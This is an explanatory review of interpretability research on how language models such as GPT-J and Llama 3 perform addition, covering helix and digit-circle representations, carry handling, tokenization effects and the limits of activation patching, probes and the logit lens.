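GPT-J's errors fit the scores in the table. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore think GPT-J usually forms the sum correctly and goes wrong when it turns the sum into an answer. The logits tended to fall as numbers grew, which would explain why the low errors outnumber the high ones.

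### How GPT-J carries out the steps

If GPT-J adds by rotation, a helix for the sum should appear at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching there with a helix fitted to $a + b$. At some layers, this helix's nine terms reproduced more of the real state's effect than 27 principal components did. They then looked for the attention heads, MLPs and neurons that build the helix.

Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by whether their output resembled the helices of the operands or that of the sum, and by how much of their effect passed through later components:

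- Eleven heads carry the operands. Most are in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and affect the answer mainly through later MLPs.
- Five heads write the sum. Most are in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last token itself and pass on what earlier MLPs have produced there.
- Four heads in layers 15 to 18 do some of both.

To check this sorting, they replaced the output of each of the first sixteen heads with the matching helix and blocked any effect that did not fit its role. This preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect. The five heads that write the sum may help explain Zhou and colleagues' result in GPT-2 XL, because attention can affect the answer's last digit by passing on a sum that MLPs have already computed.

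Eleven of the 28 MLPs, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, were enough to achieve 95% of the effect of all MLPs. From layer 14 to 18, the helix of the sum fitted the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passed through later components. From layer 19 onwards, the fit became worse and a larger share of the effect went directly to the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

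Stolfo and colleagues found a similar boundary in GPT-J. They also swapped MLP outputs between prompts with the same sum, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. This should change little if MLPs 14 to 18 write only the helix of the sum, but they had the largest effect of all the MLPs at the last token. Their outputs probably also contain information about the operands or an unfinished version of the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then used attribution patching to rank the roughly 459,000 neurons at the last token. With the top 1% intact and the others set to their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell regularly with $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, so the researchers modelled the input of each neuron $n$, before the nonlinear function, as:

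$$N_n(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\, t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right)$$

Here $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron, far fewer than the 10,000 sums it describes. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance. The terms for $a$ and $b$ dominated in layers 14 to 18 and the terms for $a+b$ in later layers, so the neurons read the operands first and the sum later, as the MLP outputs also suggest.

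### Other tasks

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test at the first operand in GPT-J on five other tasks. Each value is the average increase in the logit of the source result at the layer where that average was largest.

| Task | Real state | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
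| Whether a is even or odd | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solving x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix works nearly as well for subtraction as for addition, but does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. The gap is small for the equation and large for multiplication. GPT-J solves between 80% and 98% of the problems in each task, so weak performance can't explain the difference. Its representations must contain information about numbers that some calculations use and the helix doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore limit their main claim to addition.

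### The missing multiplication step

Even for addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how MLPs 14 to 18 turn the helices of the operands into the helix of the sum. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities from the Clock algorithm, which would require multiplying sines and cosines. The inputs and outputs they found do not establish this, because a different calculation could produce the same output from the same inputs.

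Llama 3.1 8B raises a further doubt. The helix described its first operand well, but the helix of the sum reproduced less of the last token's effect than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama uses a modified method because its MLPs have a different design. They are gated, which means that each neuron computes two values from the incoming state $h$ and multiplies them:

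$$k_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)$$

SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. If $g_n$ depends on the first operand and $u_n$ on the second, the neuron's activation contains a product of the two, as the Clock algorithm requires.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that may work this way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?". In all four tasks, the model combined the two inputs at the last token in the layer 18 MLP. This step depended mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

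The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the question is what time it will be four hours after 18:00, each group's combined output points to the angle for 22 on that group's circle. When Feucht and colleagues set only the two neurons with period 2 to zero on the month questions, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which shows that short periods help separate adjacent answers.

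On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through $g_n$ and the other through $u_n$. One neuron, for example, multiplies a value that is high when the hour is a multiple of 5 by a value that is high when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. But on ordinary sums, all 28 neurons read both operands through both vectors, so the products are harder to see in a sum like 27 + 38 than in the calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

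The calendar questions also show that the model uses decimal circles even when the answer repeats every 12 months. Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14 rather than a month, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. The probability of 114 also rose, as it would if the model used decimal circles with periods up to 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them.

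Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by setting the circles to the angles of a different sum. They had to make the circles ten times larger than in a normal run, so later layers probably also use information about the sum that these circles don't contain.

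## The view that models compute digit by digit

Llama 3 8B receives 226 as one token, so its input doesn't separate the three digits. According to the digit-by-digit account, the model still learns to represent the hundreds, tens and units separately, and it produces each digit of the result with a different group of neurons. These two claims need separate evidence, because a model could represent the digits separately and still calculate in some other way.

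### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva began with Llama 3 8B's mistakes. On sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the units digit. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, but the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 15 numbers. A model that added quantities imprecisely would mostly miss by small amounts, though errors of exactly 10 also fit addition on circles.

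To look for the digits directly, Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit position. The probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, which maps the state $h$ at the number's last token to a point on a circle:

$$P h \approx \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the digit and $b$ is the base. In base 10, the digits of 375 correspond to 108, 252 and 180 degrees on three different circles. The units circle is the period-10 circle from the rotation account, but the tens and hundreds digits have circles of their own.

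Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right. In base 10, the average accuracy was 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, which receives each digit as a separate token. Accuracy was much lower in base 5, the next best base, and typically 20% or less in the remaining bases. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time.

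The comparison with the whole number is uneven because a circle with 2,000 positions puts neighbours only 0.18 degrees apart, so its probe has to be 200 times more precise than a probe for a decimal digit. The low score means that this kind of probe can't recover the exact value, but the states may still contain the approximate size. Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison, because they need about the same precision as base 10 and the same number of digits. Base 10 scores much higher than either, which is good evidence that the states encode decimal digits.

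Levy and Geva suggest that representing a number as separate digits protects it from small errors. If a model represented 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error could turn it into 121. The same relative error in each digit would leave all three unchanged.

Levy and Geva edited the model's state for numbers such as 375, moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, five steps away. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of attempts, but a similar edit along a straight line for the number's size succeeded in less than 1%, so the circles have more influence than the line. However, Levy and Geva multiplied the edited part of the state by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, to outweigh any other forms in which the model might represent the number. An edit this large is weaker evidence about what the digit circles do in a normal run.

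### A group of neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce each digit of the result. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions with three-digit operands and results, all without carries. For each digit position, they grouped the problems by the calculation needed there. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units position.

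They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which measures how well its activation separates these groups. A neuron scores high for the units if its activation is similar whenever the units are 7 + 1 and different when they are, say, 3 + 2. The neurons that scored above a chosen threshold formed the candidate set for that digit. In Llama 3 8B, they searched the MLPs from layer 15 or 16, where attention delivers the operands, to layer 24.

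To test a group, Baeumel and colleagues patched only its neurons at the last token. If the base prompt is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source prompt is 261 + 512 = 773, patching the units group should give 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
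| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

All three models represent a three-digit number as one token, so the separation of digits can't come from the tokenizer. A change to exactly one chosen digit is also much more specific evidence than a large indirect effect (IE).

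The groups are less separate than the account suggests. When Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group on additions in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, but the intended answer gained only 31. The number with both the tens and units digits of the source result gained 11 points, and about 30 went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two results. These figures also come from the threshold that worked best for each group.

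The groups are large, too. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the addition groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in the second half of the model. Many neurons in the digit groups may respond to a digit without contributing much to the answer. Some of them look like the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues described. For example, a neuron in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999.

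### Turning 423 into 453

Yan changed digits in Llama 3 8B by editing the state at the last token from layer 17 onwards, once control of the answer has passed to that token. Suppose the model is about to answer 423, and the aim is to replace the tens digit 2 with 5. Yan first computes a direction for each tens digit $t$, using only sums whose hundreds digit $H$ is 4:

$$u_{H,t} = E[h \mid H, t] - E[h \mid H, \text{another tens digit}]$$

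This is the average last-token state for sums such as 423 and 428 minus the average for sums such as 413 and 457. Yan scales each direction to length 1, then subtracts the direction for 2 and adds the one for 5:

$$h' = h - \beta\,\hat{u}_{4,2} + \alpha\,\hat{u}_{4,5}$$

The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the edit. Yan chose them on a small set of examples and then kept them fixed. The remaining layers run as usual, and the edit succeeds only if the model outputs exactly 453.

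Such edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. When Yan took the directions for 2 and 5 from sums with a different hundreds digit, the success rate dropped sharply, and it dropped further for larger changes to the edited digit. If the model stored the tens digit in the same place regardless of the hundreds digit, the same directions should work for 423 and 723.

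Yan found that the directions keep their arrangement but turn as a set. One can picture them as the spokes of a wheel: with another hundreds digit, the angles between the spokes stay the same, but the whole wheel points a different way. A direction for 5 learned from sums in the 700s therefore no longer means 5 in the 400s. Yan's method finds the rotation $R$ that best matches one set of directions to the other, within the few dimensions that the directions span:

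$$R = \arg\min_{R^{T}R = I} \left\lVert \Phi_{7}\,R - \Phi_{4} \right\rVert$$

Each row of $\Phi_7$ describes the direction for one tens digit when the hundreds digit is 7, and each row of $\Phi_4$ does the same for hundreds digit 4. Yan measured the same effect for the sum of the operands' units digits, comparing directions across different tens digits. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, fell from 0.94 after layer 17 to 0.41 after layer 28. With the learned rotation, the average similarity was at least 0.99 in every layer from 17 to 28.

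The rotation also made the borrowed directions work again, almost as well as those learned from the right sums. A random rotation in the same few dimensions failed as a control, and so did a rotation learned for the wrong hundreds digit. So the edit needs the rotation specific to the new hundreds digit.

The main test has a weakness that the controls do not remove. Yan fits the rotation to the directions for all the digits in the new setting, including the digits to be edited. The rotated directions are therefore close to the directly learned ones, so their success is unsurprising. A stronger test would fit the rotation on some digits and use it to edit the others.

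The experiment is still relevant to the digit-by-digit account because it shows that a single digit of the result can be changed on its own, although how the model encodes that digit depends on the digit next to it. The experiment covers one model and only the stage at which the model turns its result into an answer, so it does not show how the model obtained the digits.

### Carries

Digits can't be fully independent in addition. In 47 + 38, the tens digits add up to 7, but the correct tens digit is 8 because 7 + 8 = 15 carries a 1. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and $c_i$ is the carry into that column, the result digit $s_i$ and the next carry are:

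$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$
$$c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

A model that ignored the carry would answer 75 instead of 85.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units group passes a carry to the tens. The base prompt was 347 + 231 = 578, and the source was 347 + 415 = 762, whose units add up to 12. Patching the units group should give 572 if the group controls only its own digit, and 582 if it also passes on the carry. The patch raised the probability of 572 far more than that of 582. Likewise, patching the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 favoured 528 over 628. The researchers conclude that other parts of the model probably handle carries.

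The method for selecting the groups favours this outcome. It used only problems without carries, so a neuron that responds only to carries would not have been selected.

Llama 3 8B handles carries, but the digit-by-digit account does not yet explain how. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) gave the model 100 sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, in which a carry from the units causes another from the tens, and it solved all of them.

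Patching experiments that try to switch a carry have not isolated it either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an exploratory test on 15 pairs of problems with opposite carries. Inserting states from the other problem in the pair made the model favour the digit implied by the other carry in 42.2% of cases, but the model never produced the complete predicted answer.

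Transformers can learn to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model's state encodes the carry into the next digit. Large language models may have had no comparable pressure to learn this, since their training text does not require them to handle carries systematically.

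### Models that write one digit per token

Carries are harder for models such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token from left to right. To answer 147 + 255, such a model has to write the 4 of 402 before it has written the 0 or the 2. Baeumel and colleagues propose that it looks only one column ahead. If $t$ is the sum of the digits in that column and $c_{max}$ is the largest carry that could enter it, the carry out of the column lies between:

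$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

For two numbers, $c_{max}$ is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so both expressions equal 1 and the carry is certain. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the expressions equal 0 and 1 and the model has to guess. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be up to 3, so the model has to guess whenever the column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9.

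The errors appeared where this rule predicts them. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right, with 100 sums per row.

| Case | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens only | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens total 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
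| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The rule also predicts lower first-digit accuracy with more operands, falling from 97.4% with two to 87.8% with four. The models broadly followed this decline when given one solved example. These predictions assume that every column total is equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, more often than to any other total. Guessing would therefore give about 95% with two operands and 85% with four.

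Guessing would also give 50% in the last two rows of the table, and both models do much better, so they must have some information about the units. Probing results support this. While the models wrote the hundreds digit, the probes identified the units digit in up to 24% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that allows for such partial information. They argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If $r_j$ is the digit total $j$ columns to the right, this quantity is:

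$$\Phi = \sum_j \frac{r_j}{10^{\,j}}$$

For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. A small error in the estimate would change the carry in either case. For 147 + 293, $\Phi$ is 1.40, so a small error would not change the carry.

Wen and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. States in the last layer varied smoothly with $\Phi$, and errors clustered near the values where the carry changes. Probes could often read the right digit even when the model wrote the wrong one. This explanation fits the table better than guessing does, but the evidence for it comes mainly from probes and two-dimensional plots of the states, which can't show that the model uses $\Phi$.

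Llama 3 8B avoids the problem when the answer is a single token, because it has to compute all three digits before writing any of them. The problem returns with longer numbers. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model first writes 223, whose last digit depends on a carry that starts in the tens column. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on such sums drops sharply for exactly that digit. They conclude that Llama also uses only one digit of lookahead, although this can only describe its behavior across tokens.

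Input and output normally use the same tokenizer, so models like Llama and Mistral differ in how they tokenize both. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated input tokenization from output tokenization. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit additions, with results written units first so that no model had to look ahead. They then probed the best versions at the equals sign for the digits of the result.

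| Numbers in the prompt | Result | Correct sums | Result digits the probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | One token per digit | 100% | Units only |
| One token per number | One token per digit | 98.6% | Units only |
| One token per digit | One token | 98.9% | All three |
| One token per number | One token | 85.3% | All three |

The output format determined which digits the model had computed at the equals sign, regardless of the input format. The input format still affected accuracy, since models that wrote the result as one token did much better when they received the input as separate digits.

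Gemma 2 9B, a full-size model, shows a similar pattern. It writes one digit per token, and in *Modular Arithmetic* Baeumel and colleagues found a very large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller and shorter-lived group for the tens, and none for the units. The tens group may serve only to work out the carry. So a model like Llama 3 8B can process the digits in parallel, while one like Gemma 2 9B works on the digit it is about to write and does a little processing for the next one.

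The tokenizer can also affect the number embeddings. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The embeddings developed patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 when each token held three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This may be because a model that writes the last three digits separately has to add modulo 1,000, and repeating patterns are useful for that.

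These differences in tokenization make models harder to compare. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models also split numbers into single digits, while OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, as Llama 3 does. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that 69% compared models with different number tokenization without reporting the difference. A gap in accuracy between such models may partly reflect how many digits of the answer each has to compute at once.

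## Does a large effect show what a component does?

Stolfo and colleagues interpret their patching results as showing that attention brings the operands to the last token and the MLPs around layer 20 of GPT-J produce the result. On a more cautious reading, a large indirect effect (IE) shows only that information which can change the answer passes through a component. The component may have computed that information or received it from an earlier component.

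Patching a late MLP can have a large effect even if an earlier one did the addition, because the late MLP's output reflects what the model did before it. This problem can arise in any task, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with a toy example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". If a researcher stores the neuron's output and inserts it into a run on random words, the model predicts "Prize" even though the head has copied nothing useful in that run, because the stored output already contains the result of the head's copying.

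Patching also finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that deal with the person, but not those that make the model answer with a country. Similarly, if the prompts are 25 + 7 and 14 + 30, a component that makes the model answer with a number would show no effect, although the answer depends on it.

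Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish evidence that an activation is sufficient from evidence that it is necessary. An activation is sufficient if inserting it makes the model give the source prompt's answer, and necessary if replacing it stops the model from giving the base prompt's answer. In arithmetic, one patch can raise the probability of the source answer, 32, and lower that of the base answer, 44. IE averages the two changes, so a researcher can't tell from a high IE alone which of them occurred.

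### Testing the comparison with a fixed result

The main support for the view that late MLPs produce the result comes from result-preserving pairs, in which both problems have the same result. The indirect effect (IE) of these MLPs fell sharply on such pairs, but part of that fall comes from the IE formula, because the result already has a high probability before the intervention and that probability can't increase many times over.

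Zhang and Nanda found a related problem when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences with people's names. One attention head makes the correct name less likely. In the altered prompt, that name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The head's effect of −0.022 did not stand out from the others, and they detected it only with other measures, such as the logit difference.

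Relative importance (RI) should help because it compares MLPs within one setting, but it doesn't fully remove the problem, because the formula shrinks weak effects much more than strong ones when the result is fixed. Suppose patching one early MLP changes the relevant probabilities by a factor of 20, and patching any of five late MLPs changes them by a factor of 1.5. When the results differ, each patch multiplies the probability of the source result by its factor and divides the probability of the base result by the same factor. When the result is the same, each patch divides the probability of that result by its factor. The table gives the sums of $\log(IE+1)$ that go into RI.

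| Setting | Early MLP | Five late MLPs | RI of the late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different results | 3.00 | 2.03 | 40% |
| Same result | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15% |

The late MLPs' share falls by more than half, even though the factors are the same in both rows. The share fell further in GPT-J, from 40.2% to 4.4%, but it would also fall further in the example if the late effect came from a larger number of weaker MLPs. The drop in RI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

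The logarithmic measure avoids this distortion because halving a probability has the same effect on it whatever the starting value. Stolfo and colleagues found the same sites and drew the same conclusions with this measure. This is a better reply, but they report no shares based on it. The measure also adds up two changes when the results differ but includes only one when they are the same.

The strongest evidence doesn't depend on the size of the effects. On any one pair, the patch that changes the probabilities by a larger factor gets the higher IE in both rows of the example. The formula alone would therefore not explain why the peak in GPT-J moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18. The count of corrected answers, which was highest at layers 19 and 20, doesn't depend on the formula.

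That count covers only result-preserving pairs, so it doesn't show how often a patch at layer 19 makes GPT-J answer 32 instead of 44. Yan ran such a test on Llama 3 8B, using only pairs in which the model solved both problems and counting any unreadable output as a failure. But Yan replaced the whole residual stream, so the switch at layer 17 shows when the last token starts to determine the result, but not which module produced it.

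The comparison supports the view that the MLPs at layers 14 to 18 add information that depends on the operands, while those at layers 19 and 20 add information that depends mainly on the result. It doesn't establish that layers 19 and 20 do the arithmetic, because an MLP that only translated a finished sum into scores for the answer would give the same pattern as one that added the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that layers 14 to 18 of the same model already build the sum and that later layers turn it into these scores.

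### Patching weights instead of activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, propose a method for separating components that collect or amplify a signal from those whose own weights give rise to it. It requires two versions of a model with the same architecture, one of which has had further training in some skill. The researcher gives both the same prompt, copies the weights of a single attention head or neuron from the trained version into the original, and runs the original again. If $F$ measures how closely the model's internal state matches the state associated with the skill, the effect of component $c$ on one prompt is:

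$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(M_{base}^{\,c \leftarrow trained}) - F(M_{base})}{F(M_{trained}) - F(M_{base})}$$

A value of 1 means that this component's weights alone recover the whole difference between the two versions. A head that only passes on a signal from earlier layers should score low, because those layers still have their old weights and don't produce the signal. Activation patching could give the same head a high score, since it inserts the signal directly.

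Sun and colleagues tested the method on instruction following. They found likely sources of the signal in the early layers, heads that gather and route it in the middle layers, and components that turn it into text in the later layers. If arithmetic has a similar structure, some of the sites with a large indirect effect may only gather what other weights produce.

A suitable pair for testing this would be Pythia 2.8B before and after Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned it on three-operand problems. But the method can only locate what the fine-tuning changed. It would not explain the two-operand arithmetic that GPT-J learned during its original training, because there is no weaker version of GPT-J to compare it with.

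### Components that do the same work

Patching one component at a time can also make an important component look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two ways this happens. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disrupting one changes nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both, inserting only one from the source prompt changes nothing. Researchers therefore need to test both disrupting and inserting components, and sometimes to patch several together.

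Zhang and Nanda used factual questions to compare patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL one at a time with patching several together. Patching 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. Neighbouring layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone. A joint patch also stops the base prompt's information from flowing between the patched layers, which may inflate its effect.

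Llama 3 8B is a clear example of redundancy in arithmetic. Starting from the circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had found, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, examined ten components involved in sums of three numbers, using 99 sums that the model solves. For the main head that carries each operand, the table shows the model's accuracy after they set the head's output to zero, and how often patching the head made the model give the answer for a different operand.

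| Operand | Main head | Accuracy without the head | Answer switched after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Layer 16, head 21 | 19.2% | 98.0% |
| Second | Layer 15, head 13 | 37.4% | 47.5% |
| Third | Layer 15, head 3 | 74.7% | 2.0% |

The third operand contributes to the sum in the same way as the other two, so the low values in the last row don't mean that the model hardly uses it. Two other heads also carry the third operand. Removing only head 31 in layer 15 reduced accuracy to 98.0%, and removing only head 1 in layer 16 made no difference. But after the main head was removed, removing head 31 cut accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%, and removing head 1 as well cut it to 12.1%.

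The opposite mistake is to treat a component as essential because its output points to the answer. Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the outputs of five later components and then removed them:

| Component | Correct answer among the top predictions | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 20 | 5.1% (top five) | 73.7% |
| MLP in layer 29 | 39.4% (top five) | 100% |
| MLP in layer 31 | 56.6% (top five) | 99.0% |
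| Layer 26, head 3 | 39.4% (top three) | 100% |
| Layer 28, head 18 | 45.5% (top three) | 100% |

The MLP in layer 20 hardly points to the answer, yet the model makes many more mistakes without it. The other four components point to the answer far more often, but removing any one of them barely reduces accuracy. Mamidanna and colleagues had identified the two heads as the only heads that consistently predict the correct answer. Both attend much more to the start-of-text marker than to the operands. The MLP in layer 31 raises the answer's score by 15.7 on average, but it also raises the scores of the operands and of partial sums such as A + B by 14.5 to 15.1.

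These four components may still contribute. When one MLP is removed at a time, the others can compensate, and a change too small to alter the answer doesn't affect accuracy. When Khan and colleagues patched the MLP in layer 29 with its output for a different operand, the logit of the corresponding answer rose by about 1.3, but the model never gave that answer. The results show that the model can solve these sums without this MLP, but they don't rule out that it influences the output.

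The study mainly tested whether AI agents can explain such components. Each agent observed a component, proposed what it does and designed an intervention to test the proposal. Human judges then compared the explanations with roles that the researchers had worked out from their own interventions. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly, one based on GPT-5.4 described six, and one based on Gemini 3.1 Pro described only one. The Gemini agent often failed because it took a logit-lens signal as proof that the component mattered. The comparison is small, but human researchers can make the same mistake.

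Redundancy can affect whole layers as well as single heads. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the name, in three steps:

1. They froze the state at the name after each layer in turn, to find the earliest layer after which the model could still answer "German" without processing the name further.
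2. They passed the state at the name directly from one layer to a later one, and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates.
3. They made each jump as long as possible while the model still gave the right answer.

For most facts, Hochman and colleagues found at least one alternative set of layers that also produced the answer. These sets were usually deeper in the model and contained more layers. So a layer may have been part of the normal route even if the answer survives a patch there. They suggest that this distributed processing may also explain why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the one that patching identifies. The alternative routes appeared only under intervention, so they show what the layers can do rather than what the layers normally do. The study also covers facts, not sums, where the last token has to combine two new numbers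 each time.

### When the answer appears

Researchers also disagree about how early a model has its answer. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer with a probe from layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Baeumel and colleagues used the logit lens on GPT-NeoX-20B and saw the correct sum appear only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. The models differ in size, training and accuracy, so the two results alone can't show whether the gap comes from the models or the methods.

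*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) compares both methods on a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The probe's accuracy for the sum levelled off around layers 17 and 18. On 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers, the logit lens first ranked the correct answer highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 28. Those layers are 72% to 97% of the way through the model, a range that includes the position of layers 35 to 40 in GPT-NeoX-20B (80% to 91%). Most of the apparent difference between the two models therefore seems to come from the method.

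The two methods use different directions to read the state. At each layer, they choose the number $v$ with the highest score:

$$\text{logit lens: } u_v \cdot h \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } w_v \cdot h$$

The lens uses the same vectors $u_v$, taken from the model's output layer, at every depth, while researchers train a new set of probe vectors $w_v$ for each layer. If a middle layer represents 158 along directions the output layer doesn't use, a probe can detect it even though the lens can't. Wen and colleagues explain their results for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, in this way. Their probes for the current digit were more than 90% accurate in layers 24 to 29, but the lens's accuracy stayed low until layer 30. They think the last layers rotate the state into the form the output layer uses.

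Patching doesn't require the answer to be in that form, because later layers can still convert it. In Llama 3 8B, Yan's switch at layer 17 is close to the layer where probes begin to succeed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the interpretability researcher Joshua Batson inserted states from prompts with a chosen answer. The inserted answer replaced the original answer between layers 22 and 24, but the logit lens readout had barely begun to change by layer 24.

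A probe can also make the model appear to compute the sum at an earlier layer than it does. Once both operands have reached the last token, a probe trained to output their sum may do part of the addition itself. Its success at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B would then show only that the state contains enough to work out the answer. Yan's patches are better evidence that the last token controls the answer by layer 17, but they are similarly ambiguous, because the later layers could also compute the source result from a state that contains both operands.

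*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo models and works poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it is biased towards some tokens until the very end of the network. The lens may also be unreliable on GPT-NeoX-20B, a later model from the same developer, but the GPT-Neo results don't establish this.

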